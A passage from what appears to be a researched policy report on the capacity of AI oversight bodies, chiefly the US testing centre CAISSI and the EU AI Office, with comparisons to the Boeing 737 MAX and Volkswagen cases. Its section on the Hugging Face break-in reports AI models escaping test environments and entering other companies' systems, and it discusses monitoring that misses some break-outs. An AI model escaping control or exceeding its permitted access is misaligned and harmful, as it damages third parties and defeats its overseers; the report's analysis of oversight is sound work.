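Priorities seem to have mattered as well. After the researchers released their first results in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, published an inventory or an explanation by the time the final paper appeared the following August. They could hardly have recruited and trained many specialists in eight months. More likely, the publicity led someone senior to assign the task to existing staff.

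The study is therefore only indirect evidence for Stein and colleagues' claim about auditing. It shows that agencies were slow to describe their own AI and their powers over other people's AI, but none of the 45 instructions was to audit a technology company.

### From AISI to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Joe Biden's direction. The institute is part of NIST, the standards agency that tests face-recognition software. Under Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

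NIST was already short of money. In January 2024, Axios (2024) quoted one critic who called $10 million "inadequate" and said NIST needed more staff. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blamed the White House and Congress for neglecting "the suffocation of NIST" for years. Agencies had permission to hire more AI experts, but a consultant who worked with them said it was hard to persuade Silicon Valley engineers to join the government.

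In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre nevertheless continued testing and kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sometime between late July and mid-October 2026. The president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

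The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration planned to appoint Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, but soon changed its mind. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the director was hired and fired within days. Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave the centre, but a correction withdrew this, so Burns may have lost only the top job. Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military use of its models may have counted against Burns.

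The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in early November. The AP also reports other departures from the centre but gives no number.

An organisation can run tests under an acting head, but it also needs someone to negotiate with companies over access and argue within the government for money and the right to publish. A director who also runs all of NIST has little time for this.

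### What the centre has tested

Besides its joint tests with the British institute in 2024, the centre has examined Chinese open-weight models, which it can obtain without an agreement. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026 and reported serious security weaknesses.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements let government testers examine models for national-security risks before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026).

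A government can do classified testing better than most private auditors. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need questions whose correct answers are secret, and experts with the clearance to judge the model's replies. A private firm without clearance could see that the model replied confidently, but could not tell whether the reply would work.

It is less clear how much the centre has tested in total. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says the centre had published more than 40 evaluations by June, but AI Law Wiki describes its evaluations as completed rather than published. AI Law Wiki's description is more plausible, because tests of unreleased models often stay private.

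### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, is not among the officials in charge of the testing.

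A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, reports that the officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

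There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If a report showed that one model can break into a certain kind of network and another cannot, criminals would know which model to use. They could follow a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards. The NSA also has far more experience than NIST with classified information and computer attacks.

But a public body can withhold dangerous details and still publish its main findings, as the UK institute did with its Zero Energy results. Security is also a weak explanation for a complete halt, since some reports pose little risk. For example, a warning that a Chinese model is easy to hijack mainly helps businesses considering using it.

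The secrecy may also weaken the testing. Under the June order, the head of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could lend the government its model for 30 days and never learn what the testers found. Companies that get nothing back, unlike those that work with the British institute, have less reason to volunteer. Outside researchers can no longer check the centre's methods or notice what it failed to test.

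Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made some of these points in his 26 June letter to the White House. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre had used its reports to warn Americans about unsafe Chinese models. According to the AP, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing in early November.

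The administration was divided over the new arrangement. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. Axios also reported that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, argued in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

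The government can act forcefully against a model without the centre. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to both models. Britain's government has no comparable power over a frontier model, so in this respect the American testers are closer to real authority than the British ones. But Lutnick made the decision, and the public has little way of knowing how far test results supported it.

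### The voluntary framework

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the document by 10 September, CBS News reported. The centre has a role in the framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping test results secret, because a list of who tests what, and when, does not have to reveal how to misuse a model. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done what it agreed to do, which was also a weakness of the Bletchley promises.

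### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

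The AP's November report, which relies on two anonymous former government officials, describes the looser, informal reporting arrangement. Some critics fear that political staff could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher, had already told Fortune (2026) in May that evaluations might become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

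Nobody has shown that the White House has altered a test result. But an informal arrangement makes interference hard to detect, because it may leave no written instructions. ESMA had the same difficulty with BaFin's telephone calls to the finance ministry. Publishing the centre's test results would be a partial safeguard, since outside researchers could compare them with their own.

Others argue that the move could benefit the centre, the AP reports, because being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing body can do little with its findings if ministers or presidents ignore it, and the centre lost ground in June partly because other officials had more influence. Whether the move would help depends on what happens when the centre finds something unwelcome, such as a serious flaw in a model that the president has just praised.

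### An eighth of the British budget

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the AP. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues think hundreds are necessary. The government probably spends more than $10 million on testing overall, because the NSA and other agencies have their own budgets. But those agencies concentrate on security, and a model can cause harm in ways that have little to do with hacking.

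OpenAI called for a stronger centre about a week before the Journal's report, and has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want credible tests that reassure customers, or a single federal tester instead of many. It also has an interest in a body that relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. Still, companies rarely ask for better-funded inspectors, so the request is evidence that the centre is short of resources. Some bills in Congress would also fund the centre to oversee private auditors.

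More money would pay for more tests, but it would not restore the centre's permission to publish or give it power over companies that refuse to cooperate. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

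## The European Commission's AI Office

Unlike its British and American counterparts, the European Commission's AI Office can compel AI companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse. But the unit that would do most of the testing has only about 40 people.

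The office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and opened in June 2024. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every maker of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

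### The four powers

The office's main powers come from four articles of the Act, which Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code | The documents are insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
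| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Suppose a company says its new model cannot help a beginner break into a hospital's network. The office can ask for the test results under Article 91. If they show only ten short attempts with little computing power, the office can run its own longer tests under Article 92. If those tests show that the model can help a beginner break in, the Commission can order better safeguards or take the model off the European market.

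A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for blocking those tests, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Refusing a request for information is a separate offence, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The office has to consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

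### Who would use them

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Recruitment was slow. After more than 100 days, the office still had no head of AI safety or lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. In December 2024 Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said the office had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act.

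By 2026 the office had reached its original staffing target. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

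Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people on 28 July. Two days later a Commission official gave the figure as 38, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The New York Times reported about 40 in September. These figures probably describe the same team at nearly the same size, so they are not evidence that it grew over the summer.

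The official also told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, 34 of whom worked on regulation and compliance. The two units most involved in enforcement therefore make up half the office. The other half has different tasks, since the Commission also set up the office to promote AI research and innovation.

By a rough calculation, 40 people could finish at most 20 thorough evaluations a year. This assumes that each evaluation covers four kinds of risk and that each kind takes three people two months, for a total of 24 months of one person's work. It also assumes that all 40 do nothing else and take no holidays. Many of them also read companies' safety reports, answer questions and prepare cases, so completing ten in a year would be a good result. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models between them on 22 September 2026 alone.

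Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, concluded that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would fit the AI Act, whose strictest duties apply to the same companies. It would also mean that the office rarely checked other companies.

Low pay and a slow recruitment process have also made it hard for the AI Office to hire, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article reports that at least two of the office's employees moved to the British institute in a single year. It also cites figures from the Centre for Future Generations that put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's initial funding.

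The office's work is also growing, as it now enforces rules for some finished AI products as well as for models, including products built by the company that made the underlying model. In November 2025 the Commission planned to hire 53 people for this more centralised enforcement, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In July 2026 the Commission was proposing to add 38 employees, but Soares reports that these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. An open letter from eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asks for 160 people by 2030, up from 36, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech business briefing.

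### What the Commission learned from supervising platforms

The Commission already supervised large technology companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This 2022 law requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. Voss wrote that the Commission had promised the DSA team 200 people by the end of 2025, more than six times the number then working on the AI Act.

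Under the DSA, the companies pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates its costs each year and divides them among the platforms, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so one with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The same formula would exempt an AI company that was growing quickly but losing money.

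Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges did not object to charging a fee, and they kept the existing fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct its mistake. The AI Act does not charge model makers a similar yearly fee, so the 38 posts depend on the general EU budget.

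The DSA also requires each large platform to hire an outside firm every year to audit the platform's compliance with the law. The auditor gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion, and the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to any recommendations. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as Facebook did with PwC. But the auditor has to judge the platform against duties in the law rather than a list its managers wrote, and cannot have done certain other work for the platform in the previous year. The Commission also investigates platforms itself and does not have to accept a favourable audit.

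The DSA team can get technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in 2023 as part of its own research service. The centre's scientists study how platforms recommend and rank content, and they support investigations. They remain available for later cases, unlike the engineers NHTSA borrowed from NASA.

Even so, some cases took a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. That decision covered X's misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, while the more difficult investigation into illegal content continued. A case against the shopping site AliExpress took about 15 months to produce binding commitments. The fastest case took 105 days, because TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching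 videos.

A company could replace its model several times during an AI case as long as the one against X. The Commission would need to aim its orders at how a company tests and protects all its models, or settle quickly, as it did with TikTok.

The two laws now overlap, since the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a policy research group, argues that the DSA is suited to addressing risks from how people use ChatGPT but does not regulate how developers build or train models. She recommends that the DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office could then draw on the experience of the larger DSA team.

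### The Hugging Face break-in

The first incidents to test the AI Office began before it had its new powers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of this. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post". Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately before going public. Both accounts may be right, if the companies told the Commission and the Commission did not tell Parliament. The officials did not say how much earlier they had heard, which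 matters because two weeks' notice, unlike a day's, might have let them warn other companies.

In either case, the Commission depended on the companies to come forward. It had no inspectors at OpenAI who could have noticed the break-in, and Hugging Face might not have been able to tell on its own whose models were responsible.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. According to Uuk, the New York Times therefore described the break-in as a murky area for enforcement. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, where a strict rule could hinder research without protecting anyone, but it is a poor fit for one that damages another company.

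Several details could decide the question:

- The exemption depends on whether the model was already on the market. Stan writes that one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that version in Europe, it would have more trouble claiming that the test came before release.
- The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The models did reach the real world, but OpenAI could reply that it had planned a closed test.
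- Makers of the most advanced models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A break-in at a software company might not qualify.

California's SB 53 had a similar gap. A larger safety unit could establish the facts faster, but could not change what the EU AI Act covers. The Commission could argue that a company's duty to control systemic risks begins during development, because harm may occur before a model is released. Only a court can settle whether that is right, and the company would probably have to lose a case first.

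### From questions to enforcement

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. The office asked companies whose models pose systemic risks additional questions about their duties to test models and control those risks. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents AI companies in dealings with the office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

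The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every company because it was already in close dialogue with some. Relying on dialogue saves time, but conversations may leave a poorer record than written answers. A company also risks a fine if it gives false information in reply to a formal request.

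By mid-October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. The Commission later followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the news site Rapporteur's reporting on these questions.

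These are sensible questions, but a company could answer the one about numbers honestly and still be wrong. If its models had broken out of tests five times and its monitoring software caught three break-outs in five, it would probably find and report about three. To find the others, the office would need the test records, people who could search them, and perhaps reports from the companies whose systems the models had entered. TikTok's mistake about its Chinese servers misled the Irish regulator in the same way.

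In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how its models performed in tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

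In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind, and the DSA cases suggest that a formal decision could take another year or more. But requesting information takes the least effort of the four powers, so its use does not show whether the office could carry out a difficult evaluation against a company's wishes.

### Anthropic's Mythos and the value of goodwill

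The Commission ran into this difficulty earlier in 2026. According to Stan, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The British institute, which already had a working relationship with Anthropic, had tested Mythos Preview by April, although it had no legal power to demand access.

Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. Virkkunen said that from August, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. This gives the AI Office a way to get a model from an unwilling company, but it will still have to specify what it needs, such as a version without safeguards, enough computing power for long tests and engineers who can explain the results. An uncooperative company could meet the literal terms of a vague request and provide little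 of use.

Cooperation also varies between companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the office may have to do more work to find out how it does so.

### The Commission's defence and its outside help

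The Commission insists that the AI Act is powerful enough, because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans (AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026)). On this view, companies do most of the testing, and a small team at the office checks their work and steps in where it finds a problem. Commission officials also said the July incidents showed why developers need to monitor their models.

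This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and the German accounting panel worked similarly for years without much trouble. The arrangement depends on companies believing that the office might discover a false or careless answer. They don't yet have much reason to believe this, because the office has only 40 people and has not completed an evaluation.

The office can draw on experts outside its own staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can alert it to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million in contracts for technical help with AI safety, with separate contracts for risks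 such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

There are few outside specialists, and many of the best evaluators also work for AI companies or hope to. Panel members have other jobs and cannot spend months on one case. The office also needs enough in-house expertise to set contractors the right task and recognize a weak report. Its safety unit should be better placed to do this than NHTSA was with NASA's report.

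The office has launched a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, a complaint form, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on the models. An employee who reports a hidden incident could save investigators months of searching.

Critics doubt the Commission's resolve as well as its resources. Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said after the break-ins that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Before August, researchers and campaign groups had urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, co-signed an open letter calling for full use of the powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

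Pressure from the United States makes this harder. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with the most capable models are American. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

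Virkkunen says the EU will keep enforcing its rules while it seeks an international agreement. She has promoted one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. The AI Office might benefit most from working with the British institute, which has more specialists but no comparable powers.

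## What the cases share, and where capacity is not the explanation

Across the nine cases, public bodies fell short in different ways:

| Case | What was missing | Who brought the problem to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection regulator and Google | Competence, access | French and Canadian regulators | Power to impose audits; higher fines |
| FTC and Facebook | Capacity, access | Journalists | $5 billion penalty; stricter assessments |
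| Ireland's regulator and the platforms | Capacity, at first | Campaigners and other regulators | Many more staff; deadlines from 2027 |
| German regulators and Wirecard | Competence, access, authority | Journalists | BaFin took over all checks of company accounts |
| US road-safety regulator and vehicle software | Competence, access | Drivers, and experts hired for lawsuits | Compulsory crash reports; a specialist team, later cut |
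| New York City and hiring algorithms | Access, perhaps authority | University researchers and state auditors | More staff; promises to handle complaints better |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access, authority | Journalists | More testing before release, still voluntary |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Capacity, authority | Journalists | Closer ties to the White House; still not publishing in early November 2026 |
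| European AI Office | Capacity; until August 2026, also access and authority | The AI companies themselves | Power to demand documents and models |

The second column involves some judgement. On this reading, the public bodies lacked access to information in seven cases, legal authority in five, staff or money in four, and technical skill in three. Technical skill was probably lacking in more than three, because inspectors who never saw the evidence could not find out whether they would have understood it.

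### Outsiders, company accounts and late reforms

In every case, the problem became public because of someone outside the responsible body. Some outsiders succeeded because they found information the company did not control. The Financial Times contacted Wirecard's supposed clients, and the engineers who studied Toyota's software obtained code NASA had never received. Raji and colleagues describe similar discoveries about algorithms in fields from tenant screening to child welfare. Some of these discoveries led to successful lawsuits, or to the software being withdrawn or redesigned.

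This pattern partly reflects the choice of cases, which favours failures. Still, the outsiders found the evidence without a regulator's powers.

Most of the public bodies also relied on the company's own account of the facts. Google's program displayed the Street View data, Wirecard supplied the documents about its partners, and TikTok described its own servers. Raji and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI. Some reliance is unavoidable, because a company knows its product best, but in these cases nobody independently checked the claim that mattered most.

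The AI testing institutes are a partial exception because they run the models themselves, but they still depend on the company to provide the right model. In every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors had some way to see confidential information, such as entering a factory or reading financial records. Outside auditors of AI products have had much more trouble getting this kind of access.

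Reform mostly came after the harm, although the EU passed its AI Act before the Hugging Face break-in. Reform that follows a scandal may address only that scandal. After the Toyota complaints, for example, NHTSA considered requiring brake override systems, which would not have helped it determine whether Tesla drivers were watching the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

If a shortage of capacity were the main cause of such failures, a large, experienced regulator with strong powers should avoid them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) seems to be such a regulator. American manufacturers need its certificate to sell an airliner, so it can insist on seeing the design. By 2019, US airlines had gone more than ten years with only one passenger death.

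The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

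US law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to qualified private people. At Boeing, those people were the company's own employees, who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The panel's findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), include these staffing figures:

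| Body | People |
|---|---|
| Boeing's certification unit | about 1,500 |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | 45 |
| Engineers in that FAA office | 24 |
| FAA technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme | 2 |

Boeing's unit therefore had about 60 people for every FAA engineer in the office, and some of those engineers were new to the work.

At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how a company will show that its design meets the rules. The FAA delegated more as the work went on, including the safety documents for MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself. So a company can do much of the checking even in an industry where public bodies are closely involved in audits.

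The panel thought delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

Boeing originally designed the MAX's version of MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, further at low speed. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its safety assessment to cover this change. Hours after the managers' approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

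Reading Boeing's documents more carefully might not have helped the FAA. Many were revised from papers for the previous 737, and they described MCAS in fragments. The panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from them which signals MCAS used or how much control it had. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and it came too late to influence the design.

Boeing also had a worrying test result that it was not required to share with the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

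Some of these employees had noticed other problems. In 2015 one asked whether a single failed sensor could wrongly activate MCAS, as happened in both crashes. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concern, and the employee did not pass it on to the FAA.

Boeing's FAA representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey of them, 39% of those who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Under Boeing's procedures, they also had to try to resolve questions internally first. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical points, and had to give their unit a summary of the conversation.

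At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee representing the FAA agreed to the plan.

### Capacity or capture?

The international panel thought staff shortages in the FAA's Boeing office may have contributed, and it found that the FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people use and misuse machines. The panel believed the MCAS design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. The FAA was large, but it had too few experienced people dealing with Boeing, so the case does not rule out a shortage of capacity.

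But more engineers would have received the same scattered documents, and would have had no particular reason to ask about a simulator test in 2012. They would have needed to question Boeing's test pilots and the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, or test a faulty MCAS in a simulator themselves. The FAA had the authority to do all of this.

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts on safety questions, including lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

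Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also found signs of capture. They concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the MAX was awaiting recertification. They also thought senior FAA leaders might have obstructed an inspector general's review of the crashes.

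The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General blamed the certification process more than anyone's loyalty to Boeing in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a review requested by the transportation secretary and members of Congress. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models, and poor communication made this worse.

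Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In February 2021, House transportation committee chairman Peter DeFazio was still pressing the FAA to implement the law (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

### How a small team exposed Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had skilled staff, a well-equipped laboratory, and the legal power to test any new car and refuse a certificate to one that polluted too much. Yet for years it missed illegal software that let Volkswagen's diesel cars pass official tests while polluting far more on the road.

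Five researchers at West Virginia University provided the first evidence against Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits. The researchers proposed a study costing about $194,000 and received $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

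In the spring of 2013, a West Virginia University team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around California and up to Seattle. Two were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had met the limit in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. The team also used the laboratory to check that its portable equipment was accurate.

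The university team had found a discrepancy, but it could not make Volkswagen explain it. The council took the results to the EPA and the California regulator, which began their own investigations. In September 2015, about 16 months after the team submitted its final report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had cheated.

The study took more than its price suggests. A set of portable equipment cost about $250,000, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), and the university's researchers had worked on such equipment since the late 1990s. Ewing's *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (2016) reported that their research centre had an annual budget of $1.5 million and struggled to pay its staff. Even so, a national regulator could easily have afforded a similar study.

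Luck also played a part. The team had planned to test cars in the eastern United States but could not find suitable diesels to rent there. WVU Magazine suggests that Volkswagen might have kept its secret if the researchers had found cars closer to home.

### Why the larger authorities missed it

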